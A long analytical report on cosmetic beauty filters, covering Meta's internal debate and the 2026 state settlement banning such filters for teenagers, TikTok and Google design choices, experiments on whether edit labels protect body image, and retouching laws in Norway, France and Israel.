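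Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the final decision. According to Fortune (2023), the states allege that he cancelled a meeting on the subject in early April 2020 and then vetoed the proposed ban. Outside creators could again make some of the filters, but not ones with surgical marker lines. Instagram itself would not make or recommend the filters.

Some colleagues still disagreed. One executive, whose daughter had experienced body dysmorphia, wrote that she respected Zuckerberg's decision but thought it wrong given the risks. She added, "There won't be hard data to prove causal harm for many years." The email appears in the fullest account of Zuckerberg's testimony, Feiner's (2026) *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court*. A Tennessee jury later saw emails in which several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg about them,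 according to MLex's *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears*.

#### Zuckerberg's defence

Zuckerberg testified that he wanted "quite clear evidence" of harm before limiting a form of expression, and that the research he had reviewed on filters and well-being wasn't strong enough. Some documents showed employees considering whether a ban would deter users, but he said this hadn't influenced him much because the filters weren't hugely popular. He called the result "quite a reasonable" balance between well-being and free expression, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Mosseri similarly said Instagram was trying to be "as safe as possible but also censor as little as possible".

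Zuckerberg also denied that Instagram offers cosmetic-surgery-style filters, according to Good Morning America (2026). His denial fits the rest of his testimony better if he meant filters that Instagram makes itself, or those available in 2026, after Meta had closed its platform for outside creators.

He was largely right that the evidence was thin. Kleemans and colleagues had tested the effects of retouched pictures of other girls, but the experiments with virtual makeup and the slimming filter had not been published by April 2020.

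But weak evidence of harm isn't evidence of safety, and a ban on unpopular filters would have taken little from users. Suppose a ban takes away one unit of enjoyment and expression, and prevents five units of harm if the experts are right. The ban is then worthwhile if the chance that they are right exceeds 20%, which is far short of clear evidence. Someone who thinks a company should almost never restrict expression would count the loss as much larger. More research would help settle the size of the harm, but not how much value to place on expression.

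The well-being team's plan to keep the ban and collect data also had a weakness, because a ban leaves no filter users to compare with non-users. Meta could have restored the filters for a randomly chosen half of consenting adults and given both halves the same body-image questionnaires. This would have produced some of the causal evidence Zuckerberg wanted.

#### What the federal judge decided

In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed the states' claims about recommendation algorithms, citing Section 230, the US law that broadly protects web services from liability for what users post. She let the claims about appearance-altering filters continue, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Consumer Protection Claims By State Attorneys General*.

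Meta then asked her to reject the remaining claims without a trial, arguing that the states hadn't separated the harm done by filters and a few other features from the harm done by social media in general. She refused in the *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, June 29, 2026). Surveys of filter users also have trouble separating these harms.

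People can easily read too much into that ruling. At that stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, here the states. Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence for a trial on whether the design of Meta's platforms harms teenagers by causing compulsive use. Her examples in that passage concerned tools for limiting screen time. NPR reported that she wrote that harmful filters had persistently slipped past Meta's safeguards, but her passage on harm from filters contains no such finding. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the states' allegations, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States’ Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children* (2026). The two sides settled in August.

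### Which ages get the feature

TikTok announced in November 2024 that it would restrict "some appearance effects" for users under 18 worldwide. It had commissioned research in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK from Internet Matters, a British non-profit. In that research, teenagers and parents distinguished between obviously funny effects, such as animal ears, and effects that alter appearance, and they worried that viewers might not notice the second kind. TikTok also promised more information about how an effect might change a user's looks (Grahn, 2024, *Updates from our European Safety Forum*).

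The announcement did not list the restricted effects. Dawn's *TikTok to ban beauty filters for users under 18* (2024), citing The Guardian, reported that the limits would cover bigger eyes, plumper lips, and smoothed or altered skin. It also said they would apply to filters, such as Bold Glamour, that change features in ways makeup can't. These descriptions don't quite match, because foundation also smooths and recolours skin, so TikTok may face the same difficulty that Mosseri described.

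Another problem with drawing the line at what makeup could achieve is that it doesn't necessarily separate harmless edits from harmful ones. Even virtual makeup had a negative effect on some women in the first AR-mirror experiment.

| Service | What teenagers can use | Other relevant choices |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Subtle smoothing and playful effects; the 2026 settlement covers stronger ones | Closed to outside creators since January 2025 |
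| TikTok | Playful effects; some appearance effects blocked under 18 | Outside creators can add effects |
| Snapchat | No age restriction on filters, as of October 2026 | Camera opens unfiltered; outside creators can add effects |
| YouTube | Offers no filters, according to the company | Accepts videos filtered elsewhere |
| Google Pixel camera | No age limit in Google's published guidance | Retouching off by default from the Pixel 4a |

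TikTok doesn't appear to have published any results on whether its limits reduced filter use or improved how teenagers feel about their looks. Because access changes on a user's 18th birthday, researchers could survey users in the weeks before and after it and use the app's records to check whether filter use jumps. If use rises sharply at 18 and body satisfaction drops at the same time, the filters are a plausible cause. Other things change at 18, including access to cosmetic procedures in many places, so the same comparison on Snapchat, which has no such limit, would be a useful check.

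The case for an age limit currently depends more on caution than on proof. But a limit that blocks only appearance effects takes relatively little away from teenagers, since they can still use the funny filters that many of them share with friends.

### On or off at first use

Google first turned selfie retouching on by default with the Pixel 4, after working with wedding photographers to find a level at which people still looked like themselves, according to The Verge (2020). A year later it turned retouching off by default on the Pixel 4a, 4a (5G) and 5, and it published design guidance recommending that other companies do the same.

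Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020) explains that when a camera retouches people automatically, they can infer that their appearance needs adjusting. In Google's studies in four countries, this implied criticism was among the most common concerns people raised. In the announcement, *More controls and transparency for your selfies*, Modi (2020) added that filtered photos can harm well-being when people don't know that a filter is on.

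Google did not publish enough to check this explanation. The guidance gives two figures: 80% of parents worry about filters, and two thirds of teenagers have been bullied over how they look in selfies. Neither figure measures the effect of a default setting. The explanation is still plausible, and anyone who wants retouching can still use it when it is off by default.

The announcement was still online in August 2026, and Google doesn't appear to have withdrawn the guidance. But the guidance was always a recommendation, is on the website for an older version of Google's design system, and predates editing by text prompt. It is still sensible advice for a product team, but it doesn't show how a current Pixel behaves. Anyone can check that in the phone's camera settings.

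Makers of video-call software face the same decision. Zoom has offered touch-up as an optional setting with a strength slider. Such a setting may stay on for every later meeting, so someone who turns it on once can end up looking at a retouched image of themselves for hundreds of hours.

#### How much a default matters

Defaults often change behaviour a great deal. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who end up with an option from 37% when they have to switch it on to about 63% when they have to switch it off. The effect varied widely, and the studies dealt with choices such as organ donation, not filters.

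A third possibility is to ask people without preselecting an answer. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested this in 2003 by asking people online about organ donation. 42% agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose. A camera app could ask people at first use whether they want their faces retouched, but being asked may lead them to think their faces need it.

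No one appears to have published an experiment on how default-off filters affect use or body image. A company could run one by randomly assigning new adult users to start with the filter on or off. The experiment would need a large sample because the default changes the behaviour of only some users. Suppose 60% use the filter when it starts on and 20% when it starts off, and using it lowers body satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations. The two groups would then differ by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting that difference takes 2,500 people per group by the 16/d² rule, which is a small number for a platform with millions of users.

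Dividing the 0.08 by the 0.4 gives the effect of using the filter only if the default affects people solely by changing whether they use it. If Google is right that a default-on filter sends a message, people who see it and turn it off may also feel worse, in which case the division would overstate the filter's effect.

To compare results before and after changing its default, a company should survey everyone who had access to the filter, because the change affects who uses it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with access are anxious about their looks. With the filter on by default, 150 anxious people and 450 others use it. With it off by default, 100 anxious people and 100 others turn it on. The anxious share of users rises from 25% to 50% even though fewer anxious people use the filter, so a survey of current users alone would make the safer default look worse.

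### Strength, name and reminders

A filter's starting strength is also a default, and many people will leave it unchanged. According to Neowin, Pixel phones offered a subtle or a high level of skin smoothing, with an explanation of how retouching would change skin texture, under-eye tone and eye brightness. These edits change skin and colour but don't reshape noses and jaws, which was what troubled Meta's staff.

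A low default strength may not remove the risk, because a subtle edit is easier to believe. A slider helps people who dislike the preset look, but in the third AR-mirror experiment, letting people adjust the makeup did not fully solve that problem. The safest default is zero, so that users choose each increase themselves.

Google's guidance on names advises against "beautification", "enhancement" and "touch up", because they imply that the unedited face is worse. Pixel phones used "face retouching" instead, and Google replaced the sparkles on the icon with an editing pen. Google also changed the label for the weaker setting from "natural" to "subtle", according to DIYPhotography's *Google turns off automatic photo enhancements*. A setting called "natural" presents an edited face as the normal one. Many of the TikTok filters that Hurme catalogued had names of this kind.

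Neutral wording is easy to adopt, but Google published no test of whether it changes what people choose or how they feel. A team could test this by giving the same filter three different names, assigning 400 adults to each, and comparing the filter strength people choose and how they rate their unedited faces afterwards. Even "retouching" may suggest to some people that something needs correcting. "Smooth skin" would be plainer because it describes the edit.

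Reminders are for people who forget that a filter is on and are then unpleasantly surprised by an unedited picture. Google recommends a small indicator on the live camera view and another sign after the photo is taken. On a video call, the indicator should stay visible throughout, because a notice shown only at the start is easy to forget.

The guidance also suggests showing edited and unedited photos on one screen to show users how strong the effect is. This informs users, but it also invites them to compare their own faces with the edited versions. Until someone tests the screen with users' own faces, a team could describe the changes in words and show the two photos only when a user asks.

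### Whether outside creators may add effects

Letting outside creators add effects to a platform gives users far more choice but leaves the company with far less control over what is offered. Meta's apps had far too many outside effects for staff to examine each one closely. The 2020 compromise depended on leaving the disputed filters out of recommendations, but users could still find them elsewhere, for example through a friend's post. Meta has published no figures on how much the compromise reduced their use.

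Closing the platform in January 2025 removed all outside filters, including many harmless ones. NPR lists the closure among Meta's measures for managing beauty filters, but Meta's announcement presented it as a decision about product priorities. If Hurme is right that filter culture then moved toward TikTok, some users moved too, and Instagram's figures alone would overstate the benefit of the closure.

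TikTok and Snapchat have kept their creator tools. TikTok said in 2024 that it would update its guidance for creators to explain the unintended effects some filters may have. Modi praised Snapchat's Lens Studio for using value-neutral terms for face retouching. Guidance like this depends on creators choosing to follow it, and a creator who wants a popular filter has a reason to ignore it.

Automatic checks would be firmer. When a creator submits an effect, the platform could apply it to varied test faces and measure how far the features move, using the landmark method described earlier. A 10% limit on changes in lip height would have caught Bold Glamour, but the same limit on the other measurements would have missed many of its changes, so reviewers would still need to look at the whole face. They could start with filters by the most prolific creators.

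### How restrictions fail

An age limit works only if the platform knows how old people are. A child who joins at 10 by claiming to be 13 will count as 18 at 15, and will then get the adult filters three years early. Joining with a false age may be common. *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) reports that an internal Meta review estimated that more than four million people under 13 were using Instagram in 2015. Zuckerberg said that many children lie about their age and that Meta had improved its detection over time. TikTok reported in 2024 that it was removing around six million accounts a month that it believed belonged to under-13s. That figure doesn't include the under-13s TikTok missed.

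Age signals also wrongly mark some people as too young. In the federal case, a Meta employee reported that 70% of accounts whose owners changed their birth date to make themselves under 13 seemed to belong to people who were involved in fraud and wanted Meta to delete the evidence. Meta also told reviewers to suspend an account if they were unsure whether its owner was old enough. Both examples concern the minimum age of 13. Telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old is even harder, so a strict age check for filters will wrongly block some adults.

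Teenagers can also get around an age block by editing a selfie in Facetune or a chatbot and posting it to TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, as NPR points out. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use a filter that a platform then blocks for under-18s. If 200 have accounts that list an adult age and half of the other 800 switch to another editor, only 400 stop editing their appearance.

Those 400 may still justify the restriction, but teenagers who switch to a retouching app could be worse off if they spend more time inspecting their faces there than they did with the live filter. A platform evaluating its restriction should ask teenagers about all the editing they do, because its logs will record only the decline in filter use.

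Neowin noted in 2020 that many phones, particularly from Chinese makers, smoothed skin in selfies to some degree even with the beauty filter turned off. An app that gets its picture from such a camera can't show the user an unedited face, whatever the app's own settings. Modi's rule, "when it's off, it should stay off", is therefore worth testing on real devices. A tester can photograph a textured surface or a consenting colleague with each phone and compare the result with a picture from an ordinary camera.

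Lists of forbidden edits also go out of date. Florencia Solari, a technologist who develops augmented reality effects, told NPR that the small nose and high cheekbones of "Instagram face" are losing favour and that fashion is moving toward extreme thinness. A rule that lists noses, cheeks and lips would not cover a filter that hollows the face or narrows the body. A limit on how far a filter may move any part of the face or body would last longer, although it would also cover some cartoon effects that nobody worries about.

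## Whether labels on edited images help

A company that offers a strong filter can still label the resulting images. A label might inform viewers that software has changed an image, keep them from feeling worse about their own bodies, or remind the person editing that a filter is on. Experiments suggest that labels can inform viewers but rarely protect their body image. Almost no research has examined whether labels help the person editing.

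### Whether people can spot edits unaided

Labels would add little if viewers could easily see edits themselves. In *Perceptions of A.I.-Enhanced Bodies* (2025), Flores Bravo and Ramenzoni showed 24 young adults photos of bodies in three versions: unaltered, edited with an ordinary body-editing app, and edited by an AI tool following instructions such as "flatten the stomach". They asked participants whether AI had enhanced each picture. Participants were right about 83% to 99% of the AI edits, depending on their own gender and that of the person pictured. But women were right about only 41% of the app-edited female bodies and 31% of the app-edited male ones.

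Women also mistook half of the unaltered female bodies for AI-enhanced ones, so suspicion of edited pictures can easily spill over to real ones.

The difference between the two kinds of edit probably reflects their strength more than the use of AI. The AI tool exaggerated muscles and curves, while the app made subtler changes. The question was also a poor fit for the app edits, since someone who noticed one could reasonably answer that AI hadn't made it. In a second experiment, 24 participants liked 51% of the unaltered male bodies and only 9% of the AI-enhanced ones. Viewers may therefore least want to look like the bodies whose edits are easiest to spot.

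*Altered Images*, an older review, reports that people have similar trouble spotting edits to faces. In an experiment with real photographs, more than half of the participants missed retouching such as whiter teeth and fewer wrinkles. Many of those who noticed it could not identify what had changed. Believing that manipulation is common did not make people better at finding it. Newer tools are unlikely to make edits easier to spot. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) describes a slimming edit by ChatGPT that left no visible signs.

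A label can give viewers information that they can't get by looking closely, provided they notice it. Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013), in *Reality check*, tracked the eyes of 60 women reading fashion advertisements and found that they did look at the labels. *Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026), an experiment with young adults, found that a disclosure made people more likely to recognise that an influencer was AI-generated, as did teaching them about such influencers beforehand.

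### Whether labels protect viewers' body image

The most direct recent test is *Filtering Trust* (2026), in which 296 women who regularly used social media rated ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. The researchers told one randomly assigned group what part AI had played in the pictures and did not tell the other. Body satisfaction, measured with two questionnaires, fell in both groups on both measures, and the groups did not differ significantly on either (p = 0.117 and p = 0.693).

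If the groups were equal in size and the women's scores before and after correlated at about 0.7, the experiment could reliably have detected a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The information may still have had a smaller benefit. No group looked at neutral pictures, so part of the fall may have come from answering questions about one's body twice. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between the informed and uninformed women.

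York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women* describes a review of 15 experiments on labelling retouched photos of real people. Eleven found no protection from the labels, three found a benefit and one found harm. These counts are cruder than a pooled average because they give small experiments as much weight as large ones, and they don't rule out a small benefit. If labels did nothing and each experiment ran a single test, three or more would find a benefit by chance less than 1% of the time, though testing several labels and outcomes would make that more likely.

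The review also found that specific labels, which name the altered body part, and warnings that the picture could be bad for the viewer made things worse for women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies. In one case, women with restrictive eating habits ate less after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing her without one. Results for subgroups are less reliable than overall results, but these matter because the women are among the people labels are supposed to help.

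A broader 2026 review by Marius Mauer and Meda Mucundorfeanu covered 59 studies of ways to reduce the harm from idealised images. According to Babeș-Bolyai University, where Mauer was a doctoral student, disclaimers were the most common approach, but their effects were limited or inconsistent, and in some cases people became more concerned about their appearance.

Captions in the poster's own words don't seem to work much better. In *The effects of self-disclaimer Instagram captions on young women's mood* (2021), 311 students saw photos of a thin woman with no caption about editing or with a generic, specific or warning caption. Body satisfaction fell in every group, and no caption reduced the fall. Mocking the images may not help either. Medical Xpress (2016) reports an experiment in which women who saw ordinary disclaimers or "subvertised" images (advertisements altered as criticism) felt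 no better about their bodies than women who saw the unaltered advertisements.

In *Illegally beautiful?*, Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) varied how much detail the label gave. They showed 480 American adults an Instagram post for an invented skin-care brand. The post had no label, a general label, one that named the area the influencer had retouched, or one that described exactly how it was retouched. None of the labels directly changed how much people compared their bodies with the influencer's.

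The researchers did find an indirect effect. Specific labels lowered trust, people who trusted the post less were more critical of it, and people who were more critical compared themselves less. For the label that named the retouched area, the indirect effect through trust in the brand was −0.15 points. The direct effect was +0.13, so the two nearly cancel out. The direct estimate could easily be due to chance, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that naming the area would noticeably reduce comparison.

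### Why knowing may not help

The simplest explanation is that people compare themselves with a picture before they think about how it was made, and knowing it was edited doesn't undo the comparison. In the experiment on AI-generated influencers, people who recognised that the influencer was artificial still made harmful comparisons. *Beyond the Label* (Mauer, 2026) reports a similar pattern from four focus groups in Romania and Germany, where young Instagram users knew that influencers retouch their pictures but kept comparing themselves with them. In an accompanying experiment in Germany, labels did not prevent these comparisons or protect body image.

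Mauer suggests that pictures hold attention better than text, that people now regard retouching as normal, and that seeing an unfamiliar label once may not be enough. The last suggestion is worth testing in a longer experiment, but people who see the label repeatedly could also learn to ignore it, as many do with cookie notices.

A specific label may also draw attention to the body part it names. Medical Xpress (2019) explains the harm in the York review this way, saying that a viewer who reads that an editor has slimmed a model's thighs will probably look at the thighs. The eye-tracking evidence for this is weak. In Bury and colleagues' recordings, women looked at the named area after reading a specific label, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they looked at any part of the body. With about 20 women in each group, the experiment could have missed any difference smaller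 than about 0.9 standard deviations.

Another limitation is that even a perfect label saying "This image has been retouched" wouldn't show what the person really looks like. A viewer may assume that the editor removed one spot and keep treating the rest of the picture as a fair standard.

### Showing the real picture as well

Posts that pair an idealised picture with a natural one provide information that labels leave out, and they have better results. In the experiment *Social media is not real*, 305 women aged 18 to 30 saw "Instagram vs reality" pairs, only the idealised halves or only the natural halves. Women who saw the pairs or the natural halves were less dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards than those who saw only the idealised halves. Since the natural pictures helped on their own, the benefit may come more from seeing an ordinary body than from learning that the idealised picture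 was misleading.

The experiment with 265 women mentioned earlier, published in print in July 2026, makes the benefit look less certain. In *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation*, Liu, Miedzobrodzka and Veldhuis randomly assigned the women to see idealised pictures, idealised videos, paired pictures or paired videos. Body appreciation rose after the pairs, and the rise did not depend on the format or the women's body mass index.

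But body appreciation also rose slightly after the idealised posts, which the researchers had not expected. Some of the increase after the pairs may therefore come from answering the same questions twice, or from a pleasant few minutes on social media. A group that saw landscapes would have helped to measure this. The difference between the increases in the two groups of women is a better estimate of the pairs' benefit than the whole increase among those who saw them.

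Other alternatives also look more promising than disclaimers, though the evidence for each is limited.

- **Body-positive posts.** *The effects of body-positive Instagram posts on body image in adult women*, a randomised trial, suggests that they may improve body appreciation and satisfaction at any adult age. They made no difference to self-objectification.
- **"Retouch-free" labels.** Mauer and Mucundorfeanu's review found more favourable effects for these than for labels on edited pictures. One possible reason is that they appear on pictures of more realistic bodies.
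- **Teaching people about image editing.** The school programmes covered in *Altered Images* had small benefits that did not always last. In the experiment on AI-generated influencers, people who felt they knew more after the lesson also reported greater well-being, but that is a correlation.
- **Longer programmes on social media.** Copez-Lonzoy et al. (2026) reviewed these for adolescents and young adults and found modest benefits, with formats and lengths so varied that the studies are hard to compare.

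A platform can show edited and unedited pictures side by side only if the poster is willing to publish the unedited one, and someone who uses a filter to hide acne is unlikely to agree.

### The case for labels as honesty

A label can be worth having even if it doesn't make anyone feel better. A skin cream advertisement that shows software-smoothed skin misleads buyers about the cream, so they have a reason to want to know the image was edited. Mauer similarly argues for keeping labels to hold influencers and advertisers to account, but warns legislators not to expect the labels to protect viewers.

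Disclosing edits can hurt whoever discloses them. In *Filtering Trust*, trust in technology fell more steeply among the informed women (p = 0.010). Pfeuffer and colleagues found that naming the retouched area lowered trust in the brand by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, while a vague label had no clear effect. Long and colleagues found that disclosure reduced the perceived quality of AI headshots. It is sensible to trust an altered picture less, so these results don't count against labels, but they do suggest that companies left to choose will prefer vague labels or none.

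Mauer is more optimistic and argues that influencers who disclose retouching protect their credibility. That may be true for those whose retouching would otherwise be discovered. Disclosure may also help where the editing clashes with the message. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes research in which AI-generated models made body-positive advertising seem hypocritical.

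When a platform labels only some edits, people who get used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine. The platform should therefore explain which edits its label covers.

### Retouching laws in Norway, France and Israel

All three countries regulate commercial images. None of these laws requires an ordinary person to label a filtered selfie.

| Country | Edits that need a label | Who must comply |
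|---|---|---|
| Norway | Any change to the shape, size or skin of a person's face or body in advertising, including changes made with filters | Advertisers and people who create advertising for payment, such as influencers |
| France | Changes that make a model's figure thinner or fuller in commercial photographs | Advertisers |
| Israel | Photoshopped images of models in advertising; the law also bans models with a body mass index below 18.5 | Advertisers |

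Norway's rule took effect in July 2022 and is the broadest. According to guidance from the Norwegian Consumer Authority, removing a single pimple or adding a wrinkle is enough to require a label. Changing hair or eye colour doesn't require one, and neither does using makeup or flattering light in the original photo. Obvious parody is exempt. Foreign advertisers must comply if they target Norwegian consumers.

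The official label must cover about 7% of the image, or about 6 square centimetres on a picture measuring 7 by 12 centimetres. In a film, it must stay on screen throughout. If the authority suspects an advertiser of unlabelled retouching, the advertiser must prove that the picture is unretouched, so the authority recommends keeping original files.

The label is the same whether an edit removes a pimple or reshapes a body, so viewers learn very little from it about the size of the edit. A similar general label did not clearly affect trust or comparison in Pfeuffer and colleagues' experiment.

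The Norwegian trade publication Kom24 reports that the authorities carried out two inspections under the labelling rule in just over three years and punished nobody, although the Consumer Authority believes the rule has a preventive effect. Kom24 also reports that the rule does not cover AI-generated people, so an advertiser who would have to label a retouched photo of a real model can use an AI-generated model without a label.

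Marist Poll's *Do Photoshop Disclaimers Work?* dates the French law to 2016. Mauer says the law covers traditional media but not social media, though a 2023 French law introduced a similar labelling duty for influencers' paid posts. Israel's law dates from 2012, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*. Its limit on body mass index may matter more than the label, because the limit changes which bodies appear. A model 1.75 metres tall must weigh at least about 57 kilograms.

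No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws improved people's body image. Experiments with labels can't fully answer that question, because a law may also lead advertisers to retouch less to avoid an ugly label, which is the aim of Norway's rule. Less retouching would benefit viewers even if nobody read the labels, unless advertisers switched to thinner models or AI-generated ones. Researchers could count retouched advertisements from before and after July 2022, and compare changes in Norwegian teenagers' body image with changes in Sweden, which has no such law.

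### Effect tags and provenance metadata

Platforms can label some edits automatically. When someone films with an effect built into TikTok or Instagram, the app can attach the effect's name to the post. The platform stores this tag with the post rather than in the picture, so the tag is lost if someone records the screen or posts the video elsewhere. A picture edited in Facetune before it is uploaded never gets a tag.

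Effect tags also advertise filters, because viewers can usually tap one to try the effect on their own face. A tag may give only the filter's name, such as "natural glow", when "reshapes face" would be more informative.

Provenance metadata travels with the image file. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

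1. A camera, editing app or image generator writes a record of what it did, such as creating or editing the picture.
2. It calculates a short digital fingerprint of the image and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key.
3. Other software can later check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the fingerprints won't match.

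The record is easily lost, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites strip metadata when they compress uploads. A missing record doesn't show whether a photo was edited, since most unedited photos don't have one either. A surviving record may show only that the photo was edited, not whether someone cropped it or narrowed a nose.

Some AI companies also hide a watermark in the pixels. It survives screenshots and compression better, but heavy editing can still destroy it. European AI transparency rules, covered in the next section, also require machine-readable marks.

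Where such signals are missing, platforms depend on users to declare AI content or on software to detect it. Axios reports that Meta and TikTok rely on both, and that unlabelled content still gets through. A platform has much better information about its own filters, so it could record the effect and its strength during filming and show both to viewers without detection software.

### Reminding the person editing

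No published study appears to have tested a label aimed at the person using the filter. None of the seven types of intervention in Mauer and Mucundorfeanu's review was a label of this kind. Google's recommendation to show an indicator during retouching is sensible but untested.

The closest evidence comes from the experiment with Instagram captions. Among women who edited their own photos a lot, specific captions reduced the tendency to compare themselves with others more than generic captions or warnings did. Perhaps a woman who has slimmed her own waist in an app better understands such a caption. But the women in the experiment were looking at someone else's picture, and the result applies to only part of the sample.

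Findings about viewers may not apply to users, who usually know they turned the filter on. A label should be most useful when users don't know what changed, such as when a chatbot thins a face while replacing the background. The software could then compare the two versions and tell the user that the jaw is narrower. That message might also create a new worry, since specific labels seem to have harmed some women who already disliked their bodies.

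An experiment could randomly assign adults to use the same filter with no indicator, a small "filter on" sign or a list of the changes it made. Afterwards, participants would rate their unedited faces and do the blending task described earlier. The researchers should check separately whether the list made things worse for people who began the study unhappy with their looks.

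## Rules and guidance for offering these features

The most specific rule on beauty filters applies only to Meta. On 26 August 2026, the company reached a settlement with 47 US states, the District of Columbia and three territories in a lawsuit over harm to young users. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the payment at up to $17.1 billion. Many of the terms limit when and how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram, but one bans "cosmetic procedure filters" for them.

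### What Meta agreed to

The settlement is a consent judgment, so a court can enforce it. The judge approved it within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. It took effect on 27 August because, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, the start date is the first business day after the court enters the judgment. The filter ban begins six months later, on 27 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Settling States Face Deadline to Define Meta’s Teen Cosmetic-Filter Rules* (2026). A nose-narrowing effect available to a 15-year-old in Ohio on Instagram in December 2026 is therefore not a breach.

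The ban applies only in the places that settled. The Colorado Attorney General's *Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the three territories as American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the Northern Mariana Islands. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not parties, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group that opposes the deal. Meta could extend the ban to teenagers in Texas or France, but the settlement doesn't require it to.

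Other companies have little financial reason to copy the filter ban. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, writes that Meta is holding back about $5.3 billion until Google and TikTok adopt similar daily time limits, night-time blocks and age checks. Those conditions don't include a filter ban. Meta's obligations expire after ten years.

Meta denied the states' allegations, and the case ended without a ruling on them. The settlement is a set of promises about product design, so it can't be cited as a court's finding that filters harm teenagers.

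### What counts as a cosmetic procedure filter

Under the definition, which EFF reproduces in full, a digital filter or AR effect must distort, sculpt, redefine or idealise the user's face in a way that "cannot be achieved without cosmetic surgery or extreme ...". Almost any beauty filter idealises a face, so whether the definition covers a particular filter depends almost entirely on the condition about surgery and makeup.

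Three kinds of effect are exempt:

- Fantasy and character effects, which change the face to turn the user into an animal, a non-human or a fictional character.
- Makeup and smoothing effects that ordinary makeup could achieve, provided they leave the apparent structure of the face alone and don't meaningfully change skin tone.
- Parody and exaggeration, such as extreme distortions that go well beyond what a cosmetic procedure would do.

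Meta had trouble with a similar limit in 2019 and 2020, when it tried to allow only effects that makeup could reproduce. The word "extreme" makes the new limit stricter. Without it, Meta could defend a much slimmer nose by pointing out that a skilled drag artist can paint one.

The definition still has a gap for filters that imitate contouring, the common makeup technique of shading the sides of the nose to make it look narrower. Such a filter changes the apparent structure of the face, so it doesn't qualify for the makeup exemption. But ordinary makeup can achieve the same effect, so the filter doesn't meet the main test for a ban either.

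The states were supposed to send Meta a letter with examples of banned and permitted effects by 27 October 2026. Two days before the deadline, NPR described the letter as still pending. The states don't appear to have published it since, and it is unclear whether they sent it on time.

The ban also leaves out some things a parent might expect it to cover. It applies to faces, so it doesn't cover a filter that only slims the waist. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Meta must disable teenagers' ability to apply these filters to their own content, so teenagers can presumably still see adults' filtered posts and upload selfies edited in other apps.

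### Six effects under the definition

The table applies the definition to a teenager's account in a state that settled. "Interpretation" marks a conclusion that the text does not clearly establish and that neither a court nor the states have confirmed.

| Effect | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy ears | Allowed | Text of the fantasy exemption |
| Skin smoothing | Allowed if facial structure and skin tone stay the same | Text of the makeup exemption |
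| Narrowed nose | Banned if the filter moves the nose's outline; probably allowed if it only adds contour shading | Interpretation |
| Lightened skin | Probably banned if the change is obvious | Interpretation |
| Lifted cheekbones | Banned if the filter reshapes the face; probably allowed if it only adds highlighter | Interpretation |
| "Make me look better", typed as a request | Depends on what the software changes | Interpretation |

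A filter that adds puppy ears is easy to classify only if it doesn't also shrink the user's nose. The exemption covers structural changes made to turn someone into an animal, and a smaller human nose doesn't do that. A tester can remove the ears and snout from the effect and judge the changes that remain.

The most useful check for noses and cheekbones is whether the outline moves. Shading no longer makes a nose look narrow when the head turns to the side, but a reshaped nose stays narrow from every angle. Zweifel-Keegan lists cheekbone alterations, lip fillers and jawline enhancements as examples of what the ban covers, which supports the stricter reading for reshaping. Changes smaller than the normal variation between two unedited photos are harder to judge.

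Skin lightening is the least certain of the single edits. A meaningful change in skin tone rules out the makeup exemption, but it doesn't automatically meet the main test, because someone could apply a much paler foundation, and whether that counts as extreme makeup is a matter of opinion. It seems safer to treat an obvious change as banned, since the states specifically mentioned skin tone. The filter in the earlier example raised the typology angle from 34 to 45 degrees, which is hard to call trivial because it moves skin from the "intermediate" to the "light" band of the usual classification.

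Typed requests raise two problems. It isn't clear whether an edit made by a general image model counts as a "digital filter". The same words may also produce smoother skin on one attempt and a smaller nose on the next. If one result in ten reshapes the face, a teenager who makes 20 requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one such picture (1 − 0.9²⁰). A company that wants to comply should test each request many times and judge the output.

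### Who counts as a teenager, and who checks

A teen user is anyone whose stated or predicted age on Meta's services is 13 to 17. Meta has until August 2027, six months after the filter ban begins, to introduce a new system of age checks. Until then, it may have to rely on the birth dates people enter and whatever age prediction it already uses.

The settlement caps the share of minors whom the age checks may mistake for adults, and who would therefore keep the banned filters. For methods that Meta licenses from other companies, the caps are 10% at ages 16 and 17 and 3% at ages 13 to 15. For the same age groups, the caps on Meta's own methods are 14% and 7% in the first year, then 10% and 5% in the second. The caps don't count teenagers who deliberately trick the checks.

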